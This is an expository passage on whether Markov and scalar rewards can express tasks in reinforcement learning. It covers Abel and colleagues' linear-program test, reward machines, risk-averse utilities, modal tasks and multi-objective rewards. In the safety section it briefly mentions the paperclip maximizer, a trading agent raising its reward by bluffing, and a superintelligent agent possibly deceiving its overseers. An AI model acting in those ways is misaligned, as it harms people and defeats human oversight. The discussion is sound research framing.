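For a given task in a known environment, Abel and colleagues can compute whether a suitable Markov reward exists. Their test relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. These counts don't depend on the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the widest possible margin. If that margin is above zero, the program returns the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

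It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Comparing them with every unacceptable policy would take too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An environment with four states and three actions already has 81 policies, but a single acceptable policy there has only eight neighbours.

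The shortcut works because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by a series of improvements, each of which changes the action in one state. If every acceptable policy beats every neighbour, no series of improvements can leave the acceptable set, so the optimal policies are inside it. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore pass through a neighbour before entering the set. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, so every acceptable policy, which beats the neighbour, also beats the starting policy.

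The test runs in time polynomial in the length of the task description. A complete policy order is itself exponentially long, so this bound is less useful for policy orders than for small acceptable sets. The bound also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice can use only a fixed, finite list of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem for policy orders becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

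In a shorter version of the paper, Abel and colleagues suggest using the test to detect when a state description leaves out information the task needs. But a failed test doesn't show what is missing.

They also ran the test on random tasks. The default environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95, and the default task had two acceptable policies. They varied one of six features at a time, such as the number of states or the randomness of the transitions, and drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Suitable rewards existed clearly more often under the loose standard than under the strict one. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike.

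The rule about combining optimal policies explains much of this. If the agent can reach every state, a reward function can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in a single state. In the standard environment, only 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given policy in just one state. People don't choose their goals at random, though, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a real designer would have this problem.

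In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues checked whether an agent could learn from a reward that the test had produced. The agent moved on the four-by-three grid with a goal square and a fire square, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. They accepted two very cautious policies. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire moves at right angles to the direct route and relies on slips to make progress. The agent had 250 episodes of ten steps, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. With the designed reward, it quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage in this comparison, because its designer had to know the right behaviour in advance.

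### The second coffee

Another simple preference fails for the same reason as the sandwich example. Suppose a first coffee is worth 1, a second adds 0.3, and a tea is worth 1 whether or not a coffee came first.

By Bowling and colleagues' theorem, a Markov reward requires

$$u(\text{coffee} \cdot h) = r(\text{coffee}) + \gamma(\text{coffee})\,u(h)$$

for whatever history $h$ comes next. A coffee on its own is worth 1, so $r(\text{coffee}) = 1$. Two coffees are worth 1.3:

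$$1.3 = 1 + \gamma(\text{coffee}) \times 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma(\text{coffee}) = 0.3.$$

A coffee followed by a tea is worth 2:

$$2 = 1 + \gamma(\text{coffee}) \times 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma(\text{coffee}) = 1.$$

The discount can't be both 0.3 and 1, so no Markov reward fits, even with a separate discount for every kind of step.

Diminishing value alone doesn't cause the contradiction. For someone who drinks only coffee, a discount of 0.3 works well and makes three coffees worth 1.39. But the discount shrinks the value of everything that comes after the coffee, including the tea. The owner in the example is indifferent between coffee and tea at first, but prefers tea after a coffee. This violates Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom, so allowing discounts above 1 wouldn't help.

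The remedy is to record in the state whether the owner has had a coffee yet. The first coffee then earns a reward of 1 and each later coffee earns 0.3. A tea always earns 1, and no discount is needed.

### Building memory into the state

The same remedy works for the sandwich example. If the state records the robot's last purchase, a reward of 1 for buying something different makes both acceptable policies optimal. Bowling and colleagues say that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the two-state example with a simple procedure for constructing new states.

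The idea predates the debate about expressiveness. *Rewarding Behaviors* gave an algorithm that takes a formal description of history-dependent rewards and constructs an equivalent decision process with Markov rewards.

A popular modern version is the *reward machine*, one of the 17 ways of specifying an objective that Subramani and colleagues compare. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it as a machine with a finite number of internal states. After each of the agent's steps, the machine checks which of certain events have happened, such as reaching an office or breaking a decoration. It then moves to a new internal state and gives a reward that depends on the state it was in before the move. The machine for the coffee drinker needs only two internal states, "no coffee yet" and "has had coffee".

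A reward machine with one internal state is an ordinary Markov reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends on which of finitely many patterns the history fits, as long as a fixed amount of memory is enough to recognize those patterns. It can distinguish "no coffee", "one coffee" and "two or more", but it can't keep an unlimited count, so it can't exactly express a reward in which every coffee is worth 0.3 times the one before. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* takes another approach to rewards that shrink with repeated visits, and shows that their value still satisfies a Bellman equation, the relation between present and future value on which most reinforcement learning algorithms rely.

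Both the designer and the agent need access to the memory. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes an agent that sees an image of itself on a grid and has to visit certain items. The image shows whether the agent is on an item now, but not which items it has already visited. Pairing the environment's state with the reward machine's internal state makes the task Markov.

Memory makes learning harder because a machine with $m$ internal states can multiply the number of states by $m$. If an owner has ten favourite drinks, each of which loses value after the first cup, the machine must record whether the owner has already had each one. These ten yes-or-no records have 1,024 combinations, and the best action may differ between them. A complete record of the past would be far larger, which is one reason Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards.

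The designer also has to know what to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) considers an agent rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't been served yet. Earlier methods for enlarging the state needed complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, which a learning agent lacks. The paper's algorithms let the agent learn from experience which extra feature to track.

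Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, go further by learning a reward machine without a list of relevant events. Their method finds the hidden triggers in the data, and they tested it in two small simulated worlds, an office and a breakfast. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* notes that learning with history-dependent rewards has long lacked guarantees about how good the result will be and how much experience it will take. The paper provides both guarantees for an algorithm that learns the environment's transitions separately from the reward machine.

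The problem also affects rewards learned from people. Standard methods assume that someone who rates an agent's behaviour judges each step independently. Early, Bewley and colleagues drop this assumption in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). They treat the rating as a label for the whole history and train a model that can take the order of events into account.

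### Caution about gains

An agent that maximizes expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or 0 to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Many people would take the 5. Economists model this caution with a utility function that flattens as gains grow, such as the square root. Under the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of 1.66.

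For a single choice, the designer can use the square roots as rewards. But an agent usually collects its return over many steps, and the square root of a sum is different from the sum of the square roots. Skalse and Abate show that no choice of Markov rewards solves this problem. They also prove that a single reward can combine several others only as a weighted sum.

Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the returns under two Markov rewards with the same discount. If the discount is at least 0.5, and both returns rank all infinite histories in the same order, then

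$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a \quad\text{with } b > 0.$$

Such a change is called *affine*, and it does not alter the agent's choices between gambles. A risk-averse utility function would keep the order of the histories but change the scale nonlinearly, so the theorem rules it out. Skalse and Abate apply this result to the square root, the logarithm, and the exponential and quadratic functions that economists often use.

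Long histories produce many ties. Suppose the discount is 0.5 and each step is worth 4, 3 or 0. Earning 3 forever gives a return of 6, and so does earning 4 twice and then nothing. A second reward that ranks all histories in the same way must preserve this tie. Replacing the rewards with their square roots breaks it, since the returns become 3.46 and 3.

With a discount of at least 0.5, some sequence of the best and worst steps always has the same return as repeating any other step forever. Once the designer has picked new rewards for the best and worst steps, these equalities determine all the other rewards, so the designer can choose only the scale and the shift. Below 0.5, some of the matching sequences no longer exist, and Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem still holds. Designers usually set the discount to 0.9 or more.

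The theorem does depend on having one fixed discount. Suppose no reward is negative, the return is a plain total $G$, and the owner's utility is $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. Putting a step $t$ in front of a history $h$ then gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = \big(1 - e^{-\alpha r(t)}\big) + e^{-\alpha r(t)}\,u(h).$$

This has the form of Bowling and colleagues' equation, with a new reward in the first bracket and a discount of $e^{-\alpha r(t)}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the certain 5 has a utility of 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, so the agent takes the 5. A Markov reward can therefore express this type of caution if each step has its own discount.

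The exponential function is special because the owner's choice doesn't depend on earlier gains. With the square root, an owner who starts from nothing takes the 5, but one who has already gained 100 takes the gamble, because the average of $\sqrt{111}$ and $\sqrt{100}$ is 10.27, while the certain $\sqrt{105}$ is 10.25. An agent that can't see how much it has gained can't choose correctly in both cases.

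Skalse and Abate describe an exception. Their theorem covers every sequence of steps, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, and the agent earns nothing after it reaches the end of a branch. Everything that happened before a state can then be worked out from the state itself, so the designer can choose rewards that make the new return any function of the original one. Skalse and Abate don't consider this very useful, because the designer would need a detailed map of the environment and the same reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

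### Keeping a running total

Putting the whole history into the state would turn any environment into such a tree, but caution about gains needs much less. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add one number to the state, which they call the *stock*. It starts at a value $c_0$ that the designer chooses, and after every reward it becomes

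$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, this is just a running total. With discounting, dividing by $\gamma$ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

In the undiscounted case, the designer can reward each step with the change in the owner's utility, which here is the square root of the total gained. This follows Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward, but requires tracking only the total so far instead of the whole history. When the agent gains $r$ with a total of $c$ so far, it receives $\sqrt{c+r} - \sqrt{c}$. A gain of 5 brings a reward of 2.24 at the start and 0.25 once the total has reached 100.

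Ávila Pires and colleagues mainly take a different approach, which keeps the original rewards and has the agent learn more about them. An ordinary method predicts only the average future return, while a *distributional* method predicts the probabilities of all possible returns. The agent adds the stock to each possible return, applies the utility function, and picks the action with the highest expected result. The average return isn't enough for this, because a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0 have the same average but different expected square roots.

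For undiscounted tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, the method can optimize any expected utility of the return. With discounting, it can do this only if multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ never changes a preference between lotteries. A square-root utility meets this condition, but an exponential utility fails it because an owner may refuse a large gamble and accept a smaller copy of it. For an exponential utility, the state would therefore have to record the time as well as the stock.

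For endless tasks with a discount, the proofs also require a limit on how steeply utility can change. It is an open question whether exactly this limit is necessary, but Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which a sudden jump in utility can make planning fail. An agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or finish, which earns 1 and ends the task. The owner wants only a return above zero. The agent can still achieve this after waiting one more step, as long as it finishes later, so at every step waiting looks as good as finishing, and an agent that plans this way may wait forever.

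The stock can also serve other goals, such as maximizing the average return in the worst 5% of runs (a common measure of risk in finance) or getting a return as close as possible to a target. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could reach various specific scores in the video game Pong, and they used the stock to set the target score.

Even with a larger state, scalar rewards can't fully express some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If the objective is the average return minus a large penalty for variance, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is 1. They respond that the designer can augment the state. If the state includes the first reward, the designer can make this policy optimal, for example by rewarding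 a total of 1. But variance depends on the square of the average, so the penalized objective isn't the expected value of any utility function. The larger state therefore makes the right policy optimal but doesn't rank all the other policies correctly. A method by Ávila Pires and colleagues can optimize some objectives of this general type in tasks that end, but whether it can optimize any of them in endless discounted tasks is an open question.

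### Options the agent never uses

Records of the past don't help when the owner cares about what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back.

Suppose a parcel robot is told to enter only places it can leave. It may enter an underground garage if the door opens from the inside, but not if the door locks behind it. The robot's history up to that point can be identical in both cases, so a reward that depends only on that history cannot permit entry in one case and punish it in the other.

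Skalse and Abate formalize a modal task as a reward $R^\Diamond(s, a, \tau)$ that depends on the state, the action and the transition function $\tau$, which determines where each action leads. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way, since $R^\Diamond$ depends only on the state and action once $\tau$ is fixed. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the dependence on $\tau$ doesn't affect the ranking.

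Under the first half of the theorem, a designer who knows the town can list every place from which the robot couldn't return and penalize each. Skalse and Abate object that this takes a lot of work and defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue a task in places that nobody has mapped. Modal instructions are also most useful when the designer's map may be wrong. If a simulator makes accidents look rarer than they are, an agent trained to avoid unsafe states may drive too close to them. Telling the agent to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for the error.

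When the environment is unknown, even a task that doesn't mention options can be impossible to express with a single reward function. In an example from Abel and colleagues, Alice wants Bob to press button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second, and she can attach rewards only to the rooms. In one building, button 1 keeps Bob where he is and button 2 moves him to the other room. The presses Alice wants then take him to the first room and keep him there, so that room needs the higher reward. In another building, the buttons work the other way round and the second room needs the higher reward, so no single reward function works in both buildings.

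Attaching rewards to the buttons would solve this case, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for such rewards. If Alice has a finite list of possible environments, she can combine their inequalities in one linear program, which finds a shared reward whenever one exists, but she can't do this for environments she doesn't know about.

For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that learns, alongside its main task, how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start. It can learn this without going back by using an *off-policy* method, which learns the value of one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another. The side task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the start, with a discount factor close to 1, so its value $V$ is zero wherever return is impossible. The designer then multiplies the main reward by $\tanh(V)$, which is zero at zero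 and levels off at 1. The robot would get no reward in a garage it couldn't leave, and the designer wouldn't need to know which garages those were.

Skalse and Abate leave building and testing such an agent to later work. They present the formula only as an example, and it would fail for some ordinary rewards. For instance, if the robot received a reward of -1 for every step on the road, entering a garage with no exit would end its losses.

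## The case for a vector of rewards

Enlarging the state changes what the agent remembers but leaves the reward as one number. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent instead receives at every step a vector, which is a list with one number for each objective. A parcel robot might receive one number for speed and another for quietness.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue for a vector of rewards. They are replying to Silver and colleagues, who wrote that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They object only to the assumption that the reward is a single number, not to agents that maximize reward. The disagreement is older than either paper. In a forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, three of the same researchers recall that Sutton told them after a 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as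 a multiobjective problem".

### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose the robot can take three routes, and the owner scores each for speed and quietness:

| Route | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 |
| Footpath | 0 | 10 |
| Side street | 4 | 4 |

An owner who wants tolerable speed and tolerable quietness would choose the side street, but no weighted sum makes it the best route. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on quietness, the main road scores $10w$, the footpath $10(1-w)$ and the side street 4. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more. Vamplew and colleagues describe such compromises as lying in a concave region of the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another.

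The robot could also toss a coin each morning between the main road and the footpath. Its average scores would then be 5 and 5, which beats the side street on both counts. Whether this is an improvement depends on when the owner applies the formula. If the owner judges each trip by its lower score, every trip with the coin scores 0 and the side street scores 4. If the owner averages each score across trips and then takes the lower average, the coin scores 5. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* calls these criteria the *expected scalarised return* and the *scalarised expected return*. An agent that receives only the combined reward can optimize only the first, but one that receives the vector can optimize either.

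Scoring each run separately can fail to reward variety across runs. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs that each satisfy at most one of several equally valuable objectives. Every successful run then has the same utility, so a varied policy cannot have a higher expected utility than one that satisfies the same objective every time.

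Designers can combine objectives with a formula other than a weighted sum. The forum post gives the example of maximizing one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. The robot might reach its quietness target at noon and fall below it by evening, so the post concludes that the designer must keep a separate total for each objective and give no reward until the end of the run. Such rare feedback slows learning. In a random environment, the agent also needs the totals in its state, as it did for caution about gains.

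Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward would avoid the delay by crediting the robot at each step for the change in its combined score. But the state would still have to include the totals, which raises the post's question of why an agent that already has them should be restricted to a single combined number.

### When priorities change

Adding the scores together also loses the separate values. With equal weights, the main road and the footpath both score 5, and an agent that has seen only these totals can't tell why. If the owner later reduces the weight on speed to 0.2, that agent has to try the routes again under the new reward. An agent that kept the separate scores can immediately recalculate the totals as 2 for the main road, 8 for the footpath and 4 for the side street.

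In a larger task, the agent also needs to have learned the best behaviour under other priorities. Vamplew and colleagues propose *multi-policy learning*, in which the agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs while following one of them. They expect this to matter most for agents that operate for years, because people's priorities change. The forum post cites climate change, animal rights and public health as areas where opinion has moved quickly.

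The advantage covers only changes among objectives that the designer included from the start. If the owner starts to care about customers' privacy and no reward has measured it, the vector agent has to learn about it from new experience too. A scalar agent that plans with a model of its environment loses less than one without a model, because it can keep its knowledge of the streets and relearn only the rewards.

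Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, safety and company separately. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days. One region of the human brain may represent the values of different goods on a common scale, but their relative values vary. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry person. This is weak evidence against a scalar reward, because a scalar reward function can express this context-sensitive preference if the state includes hunger.

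Games provide a sharper argument for vector rewards. A finite game in which each player has a single payoff always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Games with vector payoffs may have none, even if everyone knows how each player combines the objectives.

### Safety with several objectives

Silver and colleagues presented their pebble collector, which might go on to found a company, as an attractive result of a simple reward. Vamplew and colleagues compare it with the *paperclip maximizer*, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. In a less extreme case, software that trades a household's solar power could raise its reward by bluffing in the market, but the neighbours would object.

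A designer could add penalties for such behaviour to a single reward. The argument for keeping the penalties separate is that people will probably set the trade-off wrongly at first. The engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and the people responsible for the car need to see how much safety it gives up for speed. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses a vector reward to keep ethical trade-offs explicit.

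Vamplew and colleagues propose a *review-and-adjust* cycle. The agent learns a set of policies for different trade-offs, then selects one and carries it out. An overseer reviews the results. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer selects another policy without retraining the agent. If the agent's estimates were wrong, it needs more training, and if an objective was missing, the designers have to change the system.

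The agent could also detect when a trade-off is unfamiliar. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person or shut down. But if the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act immediately and report its choice for review.

Most of this case rests on design arguments rather than experiments. The forum post does report that, on some problems in the researchers' work on avoiding side effects, a single-objective agent was much harder and slower to tune for safe behavior than a multi-objective one. But a vector cannot protect anything the designers forgot to include. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they cannot follow.

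### Replies in defence of one number

Silver and colleagues had already called multi-objective learning a specialized case, and argued that a solution to the general problem of maximizing scalar reward would cover it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward is the special case, because a single reward is a vector of length one and a method for vectors can accept it. The two sides mean different things by generality, since a scalar method can also handle several objectives once someone has found a suitable way to combine them.

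That condition is the main point of dispute. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a designer who knows how a particular person combines the objectives can collapse a vector into one number. The combination need not be a weighted sum of the original scores. For example, if an owner judges each trip by its lower score, the designer can assign 4 to the side street and 0 to the other two routes.

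According to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, the main multi-objective methods also optimize a scalar objective, which they construct from the separate rewards. The forum post acknowledges this step but says it should happen inside the agent, after the agent has seen the vector. So the disagreement is partly about when to combine the objectives.

Some readers had accused the researchers of attacking a straw man, because reward could be enough for intelligence without being scalar. The post responds that Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar elsewhere in their paper. One commenter agreed that people have much to tell an AI about human values, but asked what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into channels. A co-author of the post replied that a single reward makes it hard to specify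 all the relevant factors, hard or impossible to learn the best trade-off, and impossible to learn about rewards that the agent does not currently receive. Each channel could also come from a different source, such as a set of ethical rules. Another commenter wanted to go further and build models of aligned intelligence that do not rely purely on maximizing reward.

The reply only partly answers the reader's question. Channels make information available, but someone still has to decide what they measure and how to trade them off. According to the post, multi-objective learning also usually needs more computation, and the difference grows with the number of objectives.

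### Only weighted sums become a single reward

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which multi-objective goals a scalar Markov reward can express. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the separate rewards, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R_i$. A goal is any rule that ranks all policies by their values of $J_1, \dots, J_k$. If some scalar Markov reward produces the same ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount, then there are fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ for which

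$$R(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_kR_k(s,a)$$

produces it too. Conversely, any goal that ranks policies by a weighted sum of their expected returns has such a reward, because expected returns add up in the same way as rewards.

The proof relies on the fact behind Abel and colleagues' test, that expected return is linear in the visit counts. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the goal ranks them equally, so they must also have the same expected return under the single reward. The single reward's expected return therefore stays the same under any change in the visit counts that leaves all the $J_i$ unchanged. By linear algebra, a linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the $J_i$. The argument needs enough policies to compare, and policies that choose their actions at random provide them.

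John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Each member has a utility function, and so does the group. If any two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility also give the group the same expected utility, then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replaced people with objectives and outcomes with histories. They needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every lottery over them. An environment can have infinitely many histories, and an agent's policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

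### Four goals that are not weighted sums

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four goals. Each has exceptions in which the extra objectives make no real difference.

| Goal | Which policy is better | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | The one with the higher $J_1$; if they tie, the one with the higher $J_2$, and so on | Apart from rewards that rank all policies equally, every reward gives the same ranking or its exact reverse |
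| Worst-case | The one whose lowest $J_i$ is higher | The same objective has the lowest return under every policy |
| Threshold-counting | The one that reaches the threshold $c_i$ on more objectives | Each threshold is one that every policy reaches or none does |
| Constrained satisfaction | Below a threshold $c$, the one with the higher $J_1$; if both reach $c$, the one with the higher $J_2$ | Both rewards rank policies alike, or no policy reaches $c$, or every policy does |

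Ties show why a scalar reward cannot express these goals outside the exceptions. If two policies tie under a scalar reward, any random mixture of them has the same expected return. Now suppose the goal is to maximize the lowest expected return, and two policies have expected returns of (5, 9) and (9, 5). They tie at 5, but an equal mixture of them has expected returns of (7, 7) and is better than either.

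A threshold count can jump from 0 to 1 when the agent changes its policy very slightly. Expected return changes gradually, so no reward can reproduce the jump. For constrained satisfaction, policies below the threshold tie when they have the same $J_1$, and policies above it tie when they have the same $J_2$. No single set of weights produces both kinds of tie. A lexicographic goal never ties two policies with different returns, but with two independent objectives every weighted sum does, because a small loss on one objective exactly offsets some gain on the other.

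### How large a weight strict priority needs

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics to motivate lexicographic goals. The laws rank a robot's duties, with the duty not to harm people first. A natural way to imitate this ranking with one reward is to give the first objective an enormous weight.

Suppose the robot's owner puts people's safety first and deliveries second. Safety is the chance that a day passes without an injury. One reward combines the two as $W \times \text{safety} + \text{deliveries}$.

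| Policy | Safety | Deliveries per day | Combined score with $W = 2000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 2 | 2002 |
| Parked | 1 | 0 | 2000 |
| Brisk | 0.99 | 12 | 1992 |

The combined score ranks these three policies correctly. A weight on safety is large enough if the weight times the smallest nonzero difference in safety exceeds the largest difference in deliveries. Here, any weight above $12/0.01 = 1200$ works. Any finite list of policies has a smallest nonzero difference in safety, so some finite weight always reproduces the lexicographic order.

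The robot could also choose its policy at random each morning. If it is brisk one day in a hundred and careful otherwise, its safety is 0.9999 and it averages 2.1 deliveries. Its combined score of 2001.9 is higher than the score for staying parked, but the owner would rank it lower because it is slightly less safe. Ranking these two correctly takes a weight above 21,000. If the robot is brisk one day in ten thousand, the weight has to exceed two million. The difference in safety can be made arbitrarily small while the robot still averages about two more deliveries than a parked robot, so no finite weight ranks all the mixtures correctly.

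However, the careful policy still scores highest, because a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores and so can't exceed the best of them. With a weight of 2000, a robot that finds the best policy will be careful, even though the reward misranks some policies it might try first. The same argument works in any environment with finitely many states and actions, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and at least one of them achieves the highest expected return.

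A designer still has to know how large the weight must be. If brisk driving in another town reduced safety by only 0.001, the brisk policy would score 2010, and the robot would choose it over the careful policy. A lexicographic agent doesn't need a weight, so Skalse and colleagues present it as a way to impose safety without knowing in advance how much safety the environment allows.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive a lexicographic reward from preferences. Their *Safety First* axiom applies when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Such a preference violates continuity. If the owner's other preferences are well behaved, two numbers can represent the full set of preferences. The first records whether the disaster happens, and the second is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes. They concede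 that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

It also warns that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, and such objectives may be uncommon. If safety had strict priority and even careful driving carried a one-in-a-million risk of injury, the robot would have to stay parked forever. An owner who would accept that risk for enough deliveries has a graded preference between safety and deliveries, which a finite weight describes better than strict priority.

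### Ranking every policy or finding the best one

Skalse and Abate require the single reward to rank every policy correctly. This is a much stronger requirement than making the right policy optimal, as the lexicographic example shows. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, for a lexicographic goal in a finite environment with discounting, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) similarly finds that random choices bring no advantage under lexicographic goals, provided that average payoffs are finite under every strategy.

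For worst-case and constrained goals, a scalar Markov reward sometimes can't even single out the best policy. In the three-route example, if the owner wants the highest average speed with an average quietness of at least 5, the best policy is to toss a coin between the main road and the footpath. The same policy is best for an owner who wants to maximize the lower of the two averages. But any Markov reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to take the main road every day, which provides no quietness.

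Adding memory solves part of this problem, as it did in the bread and cheese example, because the robot can then alternate between the two routes. But Skalse and Abate's theorem also applies to the environment with memory added, so no scalar reward there ranks all policies, including those that use the memory, by the lower of their two averages.

The theorem does not cover an owner who applies the formula to each run before averaging, because that ranking depends on more than the average returns. For this owner, a single reward can rank every policy correctly if the state includes the running totals. Much of the apparent conflict between the theorem and the reward hypothesis comes from whether the formula is applied to individual runs or to averages. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by approximating one of the inexpressible goals with a scalar reward.

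### Acceptable policies and minimum scores

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies a less demanding task, in which a designer must separate a finite set of acceptable policies from a finite set of unacceptable ones. With a single reward, every acceptable policy must have an expected return at or above some cutoff, and every unacceptable policy must fall below it. With several rewards, each has its own cutoff, and an acceptable policy must reach all of them.

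The conditions again depend on visit counts, which define a point for each policy. The *convex hull* of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. A single reward with a cutoff exists exactly when the hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies do not overlap. A vector of rewards exists exactly when no unacceptable policy lies in the hull of the acceptable ones.

No single reward works for the robot that should buy one loaf and one cheese. The average of its two acceptable policies has the same visit counts as the average of its two unacceptable ones, so the hulls overlap. Miura's solution for this kind of task uses two rewards. Buying cheese earns +1 on the first and −1 on the second, buying bread earns 0 on both, and the cutoffs are 2 and −8. With a discount of 0.9, buying only bread gives a first return of 0, which is below the first cutoff, and buying only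 cheese gives a second return of −10, which is below the second. The two acceptable policies reach both cutoffs, with first returns of about 4.7 and 5.3 and second returns of about −4.7 and −5.3.

Miura proves that some vector of rewards works whenever all the policies are deterministic and no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. This guarantee can fail when policies are random. Suppose an owner lets the robot leave every parcel at the front door or every parcel at the back door, but not choose a door at random, because customers need to know where to look. If the robot chooses either door with equal probability, its visit counts are the average of those for the two acceptable policies. The random policy therefore reaches every cutoff that both acceptable policies reach, however many rewards the designer adds.

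The guarantee may also require as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, although fewer are often enough. Miura gives no algorithm for checking the conditions, and the designer has to know beforehand which policies are acceptable.

In the bread-and-cheese solution, the second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. A single count of cheese purchases would be enough if the agent aimed for a total between 2 and 8 instead of the highest possible total. The two cutoffs make the task expressible because they replace maximization with a range.

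## How multi-objective agents settle trade-offs

An agent that receives several rewards still has to choose one action at a time. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) say it needs a utility function, which turns a list of returns into a single number. They say it also needs a rule for whether to apply that function to each step, to each run, or to the average of many runs.

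### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no trade-off. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$. Policy $\pi$ *Pareto-dominates* policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi') \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V_j(\pi) > V_j(\pi') \text{ for some } j.$$

The Pareto front is the set of undominated policies. The delivery robot's three routes have (speed, quietness) returns of (10, 0) for the main road, (0, 10) for the footpath and (4, 4) for the side street. All three are on the front if the robot has to commit to one route. An alley that returned (3, 4) would not be, because the side street is faster and just as quiet. Any owner who wants more speed and more quietness can ignore the alley, but dominance doesn't rank the other three routes.

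Allowing random choices changes the Pareto front. The coin toss between the main road and the footpath averages (5, 5), which dominates the side street. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies tasks without an end and judges policies by their average cost per step. It reports that a mixture of two neighbouring corner policies on the front needs a random choice in at most one state. For the robot, that state would be the junction where the two routes separate.

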